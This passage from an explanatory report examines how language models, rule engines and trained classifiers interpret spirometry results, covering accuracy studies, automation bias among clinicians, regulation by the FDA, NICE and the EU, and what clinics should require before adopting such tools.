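The model matters too. The first prompt in the table comes from an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model from 2024, and the others probably used the same model. Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.2's success with medical calculators suggests that a large reasoning model would do better with the same prompt.

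Llama 3.1-8B, one of the small models, misread the breathing test. Lu and colleagues gave it 7,458 cases, each with the decision tree from a guideline. Llama alone reached the right conclusion in 74.3% of them. When several copies discussed each case as a team of specialists, the score fell to 67.3%. The score was 92.2% when Llama only judged whether each condition in the tree held and code followed the branches. This last method had an advantage because the reference answers came from the same trees. On another set of questions, where a tree often left several answers open, it scored less than 3 points higher than Llama alone.

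### Training on worked inferences

Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2026) got much better results from a small model by training it (*Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*). They used three definitions from intensive care. SOFA rates the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the points. SAPS-II adds points for age, vital signs, blood tests and other factors, then converts the total into a probability of dying in hospital. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if they have a suspected infection and their SOFA score has risen by at least 2.

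An ordinary program can calculate all of these, so it can also write out the steps. For each patient in a large hospital database, Staniek and colleagues filled in a template with the worst value of each measurement over 24 hours, the points for that value, and the total. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on 15,000 of these examples. The examples didn't include the general rules, so the model had to learn them from individual cases.

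The other models received the rules and one worked example in the prompt. Staniek and colleagues checked whether each step followed from the one before and, separately, whether the result was right:

| | Llama 8B, one example | Llama 70B, one example | Qwen 27B, one example | Llama 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA total follows from the model's own subscores | 54.3% | 89.3% | 80.0% | 100.0% |
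| SOFA total is correct | 11.1% | 23.6% | 44.1% | 97.9% |
| SAPS-II total follows from the model's own points | 53.2% | 32.2% | 22.2% | 100.0% |
| SAPS-II total is correct | 7.7% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 99.3% |

The difference between the first two rows shows how errors build up. The larger Llama model usually added its subscores correctly, but at least one subscore was often wrong, so fewer than a quarter of its totals were right.

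These scores are sums, however, so no step overrules the others. Staniek and colleagues came closer to the spirometry problem by adding exceptions, in which a treatment or a long-term illness changes the points given for a measurement. The fine-tuned model still got 97.9% of SOFA totals right, compared with 40.7% for the best of the other models. It also correctly applied artificial exceptions involving diagnosis codes it hadn't seen in training, although these codes belonged to familiar groups.

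Predicting sepsis a day ahead was much harder because the model first had to forecast the patient's measurements. It still applied the definition to its forecasts without error, but the forecasts were often wrong. The fine-tuned versions found only 26% to 39% of the patients who developed sepsis.

Staniek and colleagues caution that their comparison, between 15,000 examples and one, shows the value of training on the task, not that small models are better than large ones. They add that all the data came from one database and that the results may not extend to guidelines that depend on images or clinical judgement. They didn't test the model on differently worded input. They also note that a correct chain of steps doesn't prove that those steps produced the answer.

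The same method would suit spirometry. A program could write thousands of examples such as "the ratio is 0.81, the limit is 0.69, so there is no obstruction", including many with low volumes and a normal ratio. SpiroLLM, by contrast, learned from reports that another language model had written to fit a known diagnosis.

But a program that can write these examples can already interpret the test. Staniek and colleagues say they want a model that can learn exceptions from doctors' corrections when nobody has written those exceptions down as rules, not a replacement for a calculator. The basic spirometry rule is already written down, so training a model to imitate it makes sense only if the model also has to do something else.

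### Programs that apply the spirometry rule

*New software for assessment and interpretation of pulmonary function tests in adults* describes DrPFT, a program that applies the ERS/ATS rules to spirometry and lung volumes. The study tested it on 1,819 adults in Tunisia. Five specialists read the same tests, and a reference classification gave the pattern required by the ERS/ATS criteria.

| Reference pattern | Tests | DrPFT gave the same pattern | Its most common other answer |
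|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 472 | 418 (88.6%) | obstructive (50) |
| Obstructive | 481 | 438 (91.1%) | normal (32) |
| Restrictive | 469 | 431 (91.9%) | mixed (29) |
| Mixed | 171 | 160 (93.6%) | restrictive (8) |
| Nonspecific | 226 | 0 | normal (173) |

A program that applies the reference rules exactly should match the reference every time. DrPFT didn't, partly because it has no "nonspecific" category for people whose FEV1 or FVC is low but whose ratio and total lung capacity are normal. It classified most of these 226 people as normal, so only two-thirds of the tests it classified as normal were normal according to the reference.

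The missing category can't explain the 146 errors in the first four rows, where the right answer was available to DrPFT. It also can't explain why DrPFT called 44 of the nonspecific tests obstructive. By definition, these people had a normal ratio, as did the 50 people with normal tests whom DrPFT also called obstructive. DrPFT and the reference must have used different limits or measurements for these tests, unless one of them contained a mistake. For example, each person blew both before and after a bronchodilator, and the two sets of results can fall on different sides of a limit.

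The specialists' readings make a simple programming error less likely. They agreed with DrPFT on 97.8% of the tests, so in at least 106 of the 146 they must have given DrPFT's answer rather than the reference's. According to the study, the reference came from the same specialists' consensus, which makes their disagreement with it even harder to explain. The study describes the comparison as partly circular and as a measure of agreement rather than diagnostic accuracy. It also cites an earlier program that matched the guideline's patterns in 100% of cases, as we would expect when the program and the reference apply the same rules to the same numbers.

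A rule engine's results at Duke University differed from doctors' reports mostly on borderline tests. Huang, Henriquez and colleagues (2024), in *Development and evaluation of a computerized algorithm*, compared the two on 6,889 tests. The engine reported obstruction whenever the ratio was below 0.70, and the doctors were supposed to do the same. The results matched on obstruction in 94.4% of the tests. In 90% of the 389 disagreements, the ratio was between 0.65 and 0.75. The doctors may have considered the shape of the curve or the patient's smoking history in these cases. In 23 others, they had forgotten to write an interpretation.

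These disagreements are quite different from Llama's. Patient A's ratio of 0.81 is far from either threshold, and a low FEV1 would not lead a rule engine to classify A as obstructed.

### Why the right pattern can give the wrong disease

Even a doctor who follows the rule perfectly has only identified a pattern, not a disease. Topalovic, Laval and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Interpretation of Pulmonary Function Tests in Adults with Respiratory Complaints*, measured how much this matters. They programmed the 2005 ATS/ERS rules, with a ratio cutoff of 0.70, and tested them on 968 people who had come to Belgian hospitals with undiagnosed symptoms. To identify a disease from the pattern, the program also used a test of how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood.

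The program named the right disease for only 38% of the people, partly because some had conditions it couldn't name, such as heart failure. Excluding those people, its accuracy was 46%.

Most of the remaining errors are not failures to follow the rule. About 60% of the patients had a normal pattern, but only a quarter of those were healthy. Many of the others had asthma, and test results are often normal when asthma is stable. The program identified 24% of the people with asthma and 73% of those with COPD.

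Topalovic and colleagues then used machine learning to build a decision tree from the lung tests and the patients' age, sex, weight, symptoms and smoking history. The tree was 68% accurate. Later papers, including the DrPFT study, often compare this with the original 38%, but the tree covered only 801 people, who were healthy or had one of four common conditions. The old rules were 46% accurate on the same 801 people, so the real gain was 22 percentage points. That gain can't all be attributed to the clinical information, because the tree could also use more of the lung measurements and different cutoffs.

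The new tree checked gas transfer first and the FEV1/FVC ratio second. Checking the ratio first is right for finding obstruction, but not necessarily best for telling COPD from asthma. The tree never diagnosed COPD in someone with normal gas transfer, although some people with COPD have normal gas transfer. Topalovic and colleagues consider this mistake rare enough to tolerate, but guideline writers might not.

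### Classifiers trained on breathing tests

Topalovic went on to work at ArtiQ, a Belgian company whose program ArtiQ.Spiro estimates the probability of several lung diseases from spirometry and basic facts about the patient. ArtiQ trained the program, which isn't a language model, on patients with known diagnoses, and it receives the raw curves as well as the numbers.

*Validation of artificial intelligence spirometry diagnostic support software in primary care* (Sunjaya, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested ArtiQ.Spiro on 1,113 patients from clinics in north-west London. Lung specialists with access to the patients' medical records made the reference diagnoses. The software found 84.0% of the 543 people with COPD and had a specificity of 86.8%. Diagnosing COPD in everyone with a ratio below 0.70 would have found 90.6%, with a specificity of 67.5%. This rule would have found about 36 more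 people with COPD but wrongly diagnosed about 110 more people without it.

That is a real advantage, but some of it seems to come from a shortcut. ArtiQ.Spiro detected COPD in 89.6% of the current or former smokers who had it and in none of the 34 non-smokers who had it. Smoking history was one of its inputs, and it apparently learned to treat non-smokers as not having COPD. Unusual test results may explain some of the 34 misses, but they are unlikely to explain all of them. This looks a lot like shallow association, even though the program was not trained on text about COPD.

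It did less well with other diagnoses. It recognised 59 of the 107 people with asthma, 10 of the 30 with normal lungs and none of the 89 with other obstructive diseases, nearly all of whom had bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways). Spirometry alone often can't identify these conditions, so a better classifier might not recognise many more of them.

Even an imperfect classifier can help a doctor. Royal Brompton and Harefield hospitals (2025) describe SPIRO-AID as the first randomised trial of AI for diagnosing lung disease in general practice and community clinics. Clinicians who saw ArtiQ.Spiro's report chose the right diagnosis for 58.7% of 50 real tests, compared with 49.7% for those who worked without it. Only 133 of the 234 clinicians who joined the trial completed it. Specialists seem to benefit too. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Spirometry in Primary Healthcare*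 reports that 62 lung specialists improved their accuracy from 69.3% to 74.6% with a program that explained its predictions, and that the specialists and the program together did better than the program alone.

NICE's *Digital technologies for applying algorithms to spirometry* (2026), guidance for England's health service, allows clinics to use ArtiQ.Spiro for three years while its makers gather more evidence, provided that a clinician makes the final diagnosis. NICE wants more research on three competing programs before the health service pays for them. One of these, EasyOne Connect, uses only rules, so NICE evidently doesn't think that following a guideline faithfully is enough to show that a program helps patients.

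### Dividing the work

A language model can still do some of this work. In Izmir, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro copied every number from the reports correctly but often chose the wrong pattern. This suggests having the model extract the numbers, using code to classify them, and then having the model explain the result. Lu and colleagues divided the work the same way for lung cancer.

For spirometry, the code is short:

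```
if the test is unusable or a value is missing:
    stop and report "cannot interpret"
if FEV1 / FVC differs from the printed ratio by more than 0.01:
    stop and report "check the numbers"
```

ratio_limit = LLN of the ratio      (or 0.70)
low_ratio   = ratio < ratio_limit
low_FVC     = FVC < LLN of FVC

if low_ratio and low_FVC:        "obstructive, possibly mixed"
else if low_ratio:               "obstructive"
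else if low_FVC:                 "possible restriction"
else if FEV1 < LLN of FEV1:      "low FEV1 without obstruction"
else:                            "normal"
```

Patient A has an FEV1 of 2.10 L and an FVC of 2.60 L. Dividing FEV1 by FVC gives 0.808, which is close enough to the printed ratio of 0.81. The ratio is above its limit of 0.69, so `low_ratio` is false. FVC is below its limit of 2.80 L, so the code reports possible restriction and stops before the line that compares FEV1 with its limit. A's low FEV1 therefore can't affect the answer.

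The code also needs volumes for patients B and C. If theirs are all above their limits, the results are:

| Patient | Ratio | LLN of the ratio | Result with the LLN | Result with 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.69 | possible restriction | possible restriction |
| B | 0.68 | 0.65 | normal | obstructive |
| C | 0.72 | 0.75 | obstructive | normal |

The code forces the clinic to choose one of the two thresholds, though it doesn't settle the dispute between them. Everyone can see the choice, and the code applies it to every patient. A laboratory that also measures total lung capacity could add a line of code to separate true restriction from the nonspecific pattern that DrPFT couldn't report.

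Nobody appears to have tested this whole chain on spirometry reports. Özkan and colleagues already have the data to do so, since their models extracted the values and the reports included the limits. The results might still differ from their specialists' readings, because the specialists seem to have called some tests obstructive when the ratio was above its LLN.

### What can still go wrong

The code depends on the model to supply the right numbers. If the model read A's FVC as 3.60 L, the second check would stop the program because the calculated ratio, 0.58, would not match the printed ratio, 0.81. But if the model copied the results from before the bronchodilator instead of those from after it, the numbers would be consistent with one another and the check would pass.

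Lu and colleagues' results show how much bad inputs can reduce a rule engine's accuracy. When the model filled in a fixed set of fields and code worked out the stage of the cancer, the rule engine chose the right scenario for 67.0% of patients. When the model supplied a free-text summary and its own guess at the stage, the figure fell to 24.7%, although the rules for choosing the scenario were the same. Input errors should be less of a problem in spirometry, because extracting printed numbers is much easier than summarising a cancer patient's history. The extraction may not even need a language model. Huang and colleagues' program took the numbers from PDF reports, although such a program has to be adapted to each hospital's layout.

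Missing values are another danger. Lu and colleagues' system filled some gaps with default values, and they didn't test a version that refused to answer. For spirometry, refusing is safer, because every later step would use a made-up LLN as if it were real.

If the report doesn't print the limits, the code has to calculate them, and it can use the wrong reference equation or the wrong height. Such an error would hardly matter for detecting obstruction in patient A, whose ratio is far above its limit. But A's FVC is only 0.20 L below its limit, and an equation for a different population could easily put it in the normal range. C's diagnosis depends on a difference of 0.03 in the ratio. The two hospitals in Jeddah used different equations, so a program written for one could misclassify borderline patients at the other.

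The hardest problem is in the first line of the code, where someone has to decide whether the test is usable. Neither DrPFT nor the Duke program can do this. Poor technique can hide obstruction, and *Development of an Intelligent Clinical Decision Support System for Spirometry Quality Control* warns that it can also produce false positives. Only a quarter of a sample of 200 tests from the London clinics were of high quality for both FEV1 and FVC. ArtiQ.Spiro gave the correct diagnosis in 61.7% of the tests with a good FEV1 measurement and 46.2% of those without one, although its accuracy for COPD barely changed.

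Letting a general-purpose model decide whether a spirometry test is usable would be risky, since GPT-5.5 accepted some unusable tests in the study by Al-Otaibi and colleagues. Specialised programs may do better, though the review *Artificial Intelligence for Spirometry Quality Evaluation* found only six studies of them. Three of the models had an AUROC above 0.88, but the studies differed too much in their aims and methods to show which approach works best. Until there is better evidence, a trained person should probably make this decision.

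The code can also contain mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the rules for Lu and colleagues' system. The researchers checked the rules against the guidelines, but no independent clinicians did. A spirometry program is short enough for a lung specialist to read in full, and A, B and C would make good test cases for it.

Finally, the model can contradict the code when it explains the result. It might report that A has no obstruction and then add that the low FEV1 suggests early COPD. In a similar test, Lu and colleagues kept the calculated cancer stage the same and changed only the source of the explanation. A language model that graded the explanations gave them 70.8 out of 100 when they came from the rules that had set the stage, and 46.5 when they came from the model. A clinic could avoid most of this risk by printing the code's result and the two numbers behind it at the top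 of the report, and using fixed sentences for the interpretation. This would leave the model little to write, which may be best for a report this simple.

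## What do these failures mean for using language models in medicine?

Percentages hide how many people an error affects, so it helps to convert the Izmir results into patients. Of the 362 tests that Özkan and colleagues analysed, the specialists called 110 obstructive. After the written guidance, GPT-5.2 failed to mention obstruction in 28 of these and Gemini 3 Pro in 42. Scaled up to 1,000 tests:

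- obstructive tests: 110 / 362 × 1,000 = 304
- missed by GPT-5.2: 28 / 362 × 1,000 = 77
- missed by Gemini: 42 / 362 × 1,000 = 116

The table shows what the models would have called the 304 obstructive tests. Rounding means that the columns don't always add up exactly.

| Model's label | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructive | 193 | 58 |
| Mixed, which includes obstruction | 33 | 130 |
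| Restrictive | 69 | 97 |
| Normal | 8 | 19 |

Gemini also called 8 of the 11 mixed tests restrictive, which adds 22 missed cases per 1,000 tests. But it reported obstruction where the specialists saw none only about 8 times per 1,000 tests, compared with 44 to 72 times for GPT-5.2.

These figures are rough because they are based on only 110 obstructive tests. Assuming 304 of every 1,000 tests show obstruction, the 95% confidence intervals are about 55 to 104 misses per 1,000 tests for GPT-5.2 and 90 to 144 for Gemini. The totals also depend on how common obstruction is. If only 10% of a clinic's tests showed it, the same miss rates would give 25 misses per 1,000 tests for GPT-5.2 and 38 for Gemini.

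Other problems bias the estimates in opposite directions. Some of the "misses" may be correct by the written rule, since the specialists don't seem to have followed it every time. But the models would probably have done worse on the 138 tests left out of the analysis.

### What a wrong reading does to the patient

A person whose obstruction goes unnoticed may miss out on treatment. Royal Brompton and Harefield hospitals cite a lung charity's estimate that one in four people with COPD already waits at least five years for a diagnosis, and one in eight waits more than a decade. Calling an obstructed result "normal" is probably the most harmful mistake, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop looking.

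A false diagnosis of COPD can lead to unnecessary treatment. NICE warns that bronchodilators may carry a cardiovascular risk, and that people can keep a wrong diagnosis for life. Among 1,000 people like the UK Biobank volunteers, about 46 would have COPD, and Llama 3.1, at its reported specificity of 12.5%, would wrongly diagnose it in about 835 of the other 954. A clinic would soon notice so many false diagnoses and stop using the tool, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a single test has no way to notice the pattern.

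The effects of a false "restrictive" label are more mixed. In Izmir, about half of the models' "restrictive" labels were wrong after the guidance (50 of 101 for GPT-5.2 and 49 of 103 for Gemini). A clinic that measured lung volumes in everyone with this label would test about 280 people per 1,000, compared with 160 if it followed the specialists. The extra tests would waste appointments, but they would also give a laboratory a second chance to notice the low ratio. The models also missed few of the people with true restriction, some of whom have scarring of the lungs. *Using artificial intelligence to improve spirometry provision* (Adams, Smets and colleagues, 2024) cites five-year death rates of up to 80% for this group of diseases, and diagnostic delays from seven months to more than five years.

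Misreadings can also matter outside the clinic. In Türkiye, officials may use lung function to assess disability, and Özkan and colleagues point out that misidentifying the pattern could affect the outcome.

The total harm from such errors is unknown. NICE's committee considered four spirometry programs and found no studies of them that reported deaths, hospital admissions or time to diagnosis. The harms above are plausible, but they are inferred from knowledge of the diseases and their treatments rather than from following patients whose tests were misread.

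### Would a doctor catch the error?

Özkan and colleagues want specialists to supervise any use of these models, and NICE requires a clinician to make the final diagnosis. Such oversight protects patients only if the clinician notices when the software is wrong. People tend to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan that studied this problem. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

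Doctors with the error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half the advice was flawed, the loss on those cases could have been about twice as large. The doctors were free to ignore the model, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted it.

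The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left the doctors worse off than no advice. A mammogram-reading study described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* comes closer to answering that. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust as a mostly accurate product would in real life. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

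In that study, experience reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A breast imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more training protected doctors (odds ratio 0.09), although its sample was small.

References to medical literature can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors used a system that answered questions and cited its sources. Each doctor answered alone, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

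The danger lay in cases where the doctor was right and the system was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 such cases in which they thought no citation supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 in which at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the seemingly supported errors may also have been harder to spot. But the same thing could easily happen in spirometry. A model could call a test restrictive and correctly quote a guideline on what a low FVC suggests, and the quotation would look like support even if the ratio was also low.

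Doctors don't always copy what a chatbot writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, from a randomised trial in real consultations. A classifier could hardly tell the two groups' notes apart, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. The trial wasn't designed to plant a wrong diagnosis, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have handled one.

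Checking a spirometry report should be easier than checking a mammogram, since the reader only has to compare the ratio with its LLN. But no trial seems to have measured how often clinicians catch a language model's wrong readings. Doctors who use the model to save time may be the least likely to make the comparison.

### How well do clinics manage without AI?

In many clinics, the alternative to software is a nurse or family doctor with limited training, not a panel of three lung specialists. Adams and colleagues cite a Dutch finding that only 13.4% of spirometry in primary care fully met the ATS/ERS guidelines. Al-Otaibi and colleagues report that assessors in the same research agreed on the diagnosis with a kappa of only 0.39 to 0.44. GPT-5.2's kappa with the specialists in Izmir was about 0.6. The comparison is loose, because one kappa is for diseases and the other is for patterns, but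 it suggests the model might not be worse than current practice in some places.

In SPIRO-AID, the British trial of ArtiQ.Spiro, unaided clinicians in primary care chose the right diagnosis only about half the time. The software raised accuracy by 9 percentage points overall and by 16 for COPD. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Spirometry in Primary Healthcare* describes a European study in which even hospital specialists, 120 of them, named the right disease from full lung function tests just 44.6% of the time, compared with 82% for a machine-learning program.

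Although the software helped clinicians in SPIRO-AID, NICE reports that it made no significant difference to how well they recognised the pattern, the step that GPT-5.2 and Gemini got wrong in Izmir. The committee also noted that only 20% of the trial's tests were normal, so the trial provides little evidence about false alarms in a clinic where many more people are healthy.

According to Royal Brompton and Harefield hospitals, the ArtiQ.Spiro software alone was more accurate than clinicians who used it. The clinicians must therefore have rejected its correct suggestions more often than they fixed its mistakes. Hospital specialists who used the software, however, were more accurate than the software alone. Requiring human review can thus raise or lower accuracy, depending on who does the reviewing. ArtiQ.Spiro is a specialised classifier, so these results don't show whether a general-purpose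 language model would help.

The strongest argument for wider use is that many people can't get a good reading. NICE cites an estimate that 200 to 250 in every 500,000 people are waiting for tests, and Management in Practice, a British trade publication, reports that over half of England's regional care systems lacked the capacity to meet demand. One hospital consultant interviewed for *Spirometry services in England post-pandemic and the potential role of AI* welcomed software because of a "massive workforce shortage", but only if studies had shown that it worked.

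Adams and colleagues tried the software ArtiQ.Spiro with two clinicians and 51 patients in Sunderland. In two cases, the software's suggestion led to a referral that confirmed scarring of the lungs. The time to interpret a test fell from 10.6 minutes without the software to 5.6 minutes with it. But the clinicians always read each test without the software first, so some of the reduction probably came from having just seen the test. Three of the five researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

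They also estimate that their region could save £1.26 million a year. The estimate assumes that a junior nurse carries out the test and the software interprets it, and it includes no cost for a senior colleague's time. Under NICE's conditions, a clinician must still assess the patient and make the diagnosis, so the real saving would be smaller.

Speed and access are good reasons to use software that reads spirometry well, but weaker reasons to use a general-purpose model that misses a quarter or more of obstructive tests, especially when a rule engine can apply the same rule at almost no cost. If thousands of clinics use the same model, it can also repeat the same mistake in all of them, whereas doctors' mistakes vary. There is a better case for using a language model to do things a rule engine can't, such as explaining the result to a patient.

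### A patient with a chatbot

Suppose patient A photographs the report, uploads it to a chatbot and writes, "I used to smoke. Is this COPD?" The report shows two low volumes, and the message mentions both smoking and COPD. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) warn in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* that a patient's preferred explanation can steer a model's reasoning. The hint experiments with exam questions are consistent with this warning, since a suggested wrong answer changed most of the models' choices.

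A patient is also less likely than a doctor to notice a mistake. A safer question would be, "Is my FEV1/FVC ratio above or below the lower limit of normal printed next to it?" Models have generally done better on narrow questions, although nobody appears to have tested this one. Patients usually have some protection because a clinician ordered the test and will discuss the result with them. The risk is greater if the chatbot's answer persuades them to skip that discussion or change their medication.

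There are no reliable figures on how many people upload spirometry reports to chatbots. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA's January 2026 guidance, confirms that the agency's policies still cover device software for patients. A general chatbot can fall outside those policies if its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis, even though people use it that way.

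The FDA is considering tighter rules for products that do offer such functions. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that functions for patients may need stronger controls because patients are worse at recognising errors.

People in the European Union have had a right since 2 August 2026 to know when they are dealing with an AI system, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Knowing this doesn't make the system's answer about A's lungs more accurate.

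### A clinician who wants a second reading

A doctor might read A's test and then ask a model whether it agrees. Trials of this kind of help have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two trials by Goh and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

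It still makes sense for doctors to interpret spirometry before seeing the model's answer, because a doctor who has already compared the ratio with its LLN has a specific reason to doubt a model that disagrees. If the model's answer comes first, the doctor may never make the comparison. Answering first won't prevent every error, since the dermatologists also did so and still abandoned some correct answers.

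US law excludes some software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must support a health professional's decision and let that person independently review the basis for its recommendation. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains another condition that matters more here: the software must not analyse a medical image, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals.

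A spirometer's curve is probably such a signal. A tool that only compares A's printed ratio with its printed limit is therefore more likely to escape device regulation than one that also examines the curve. But a tool has to examine the curve to recognise an unusable test, so the rules could encourage developers to leave out a check that makes the tool safer.

The January guidance also relaxed the rules on software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA won't enforce its device requirements against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions, according to *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by another law firm, Covington. A reading of "obstructive" might qualify. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA issued the guidance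 without asking for public comment and that the guidance never specifically mentions AI.

### Software that writes the report

Software that interprets breathing tests is already in use, but the products NICE assessed are rule engines or classifiers rather than general-purpose chatbots. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

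The FDA is still deciding how to regulate such devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). According to the law firm Katten's summary, *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* (2026), the agency would base its requirements on how independently a device acts and how serious the clinical consequences are. A device would also have to pass a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

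Under this scheme, a program that sent A a finished report without review would face stricter requirements than one that drafted the report for a doctor. The clinical confirmation would matter because a model can pass medical exams and still fail to check the ratio.

The consultation closed in October with more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from the professional society RAPS. Groups representing doctors and hospitals are campaigning for developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because they say developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly set rules could delay patients' access to useful tools (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). In early November the FDA still planned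 to develop a policy (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Developers can't do all the testing, though, because they may not know which reference equations, spirometers and patients a particular clinic has.

European device law generally puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. ArtiQ.Spiro and EasyOne Connect both have a class IIa CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, but NICE found no relevant studies of EasyOne Connect. A buyer therefore can't tell from a CE mark how accurately a program reads spirometry.

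The EU's AI Act will add duties, such as risk management and human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. The version passed in 2024 included medical software in this group if device law required an outside assessment. The EU has since postponed these duties. Mills gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. The later date appears to apply to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

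In its guidance on large multimodal models, first published in January 2024, the World Health Organization warns about automation bias and recommends that independent bodies audit widely used models after release. The WHO has no power to approve or ban such software, and companies aren't bound by its advice, but a health ministry could adopt it.

### What to require before using one

Since none of these rules yet guarantees a correct reading, a clinic has to ask for its own evidence. Overall accuracy is not enough, because if 10% of the clinic's patients have obstruction, a program that calls everyone normal can still score up to 90%. The supplier should give results for each pattern and separately count how often the program fails to mention obstruction at all.

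Those results need enough tests behind them. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, an evaluator needs roughly:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138 obstructive tests

At the rate of obstruction in Izmir, this means about 450 usable tests. The mixed pattern was so rare there that a random sample would need about 4,500 tests, so it makes more sense to select mixed tests deliberately. The evaluator should also include many people like patient A, with low volumes and a normal ratio. Even if a program makes no mistakes on 100 of them, its true error rate could be as high as 3%.

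Evaluations should report results for borderline tests separately. Özkan and colleagues hadn't defined borderline tests in advance, so they couldn't say whether the models' errors were concentrated there. An evaluator could count a test as borderline if its ratio is within 0.05 of the threshold. Mistakes on these tests are often forgivable because a repeat test might change the answer, but that doesn't excuse a mistake on a ratio of 0.81 with a limit of 0.69.

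The supplier should also state which threshold and reference equations the program uses, and whether it is designed for results from before or after a bronchodilator. Of the four products in NICE's guidance, three follow the ATS/ERS guidelines, while the fourth, LungHealth, uses several others, including GOLD's. Two programs could therefore give patient B opposite readings even if both were working correctly.

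Each test should go through the program several times, because GPT-5.5 often changed its answer when it was given the same Jeddah report again. A clinic might accept small changes in wording, but the pattern should stay the same. If it doesn't, the program should flag the change and send the test to a person.

Before the program names a pattern, either it or a qualified person must also check that the test is usable. Evaluating this step requires many faulty tests of different kinds. Al-Otaibi and colleagues had only 18 tests that the therapist had rejected, which they acknowledge is too few to draw firm conclusions about how well GPT-5.5 spots poor tests.

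The people who will use the program should take part in the evaluation. NICE wants evidence from staff with different levels of experience, because a program may help a specialist but mislead a beginner. The automation bias trials are a reason to add some deliberately wrong readings, with the ratio and its limit clearly visible, and count how many the staff catch. If staff miss most of these errors, the clinic can't rely on human review to catch the program's own.

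Finally, the clinic should keep a fixed set of tests and rerun it whenever the supplier changes the program, the prompt or the underlying model. Katten reports that the FDA may expect manufacturers to monitor the underlying model too. The clinic should again check the results for each pattern, because overall accuracy can hide a change, as it did with Gemini in Izmir. With an ordinary web chatbot, the company may update the model without telling the clinic, which would then be using a version it had never tested.
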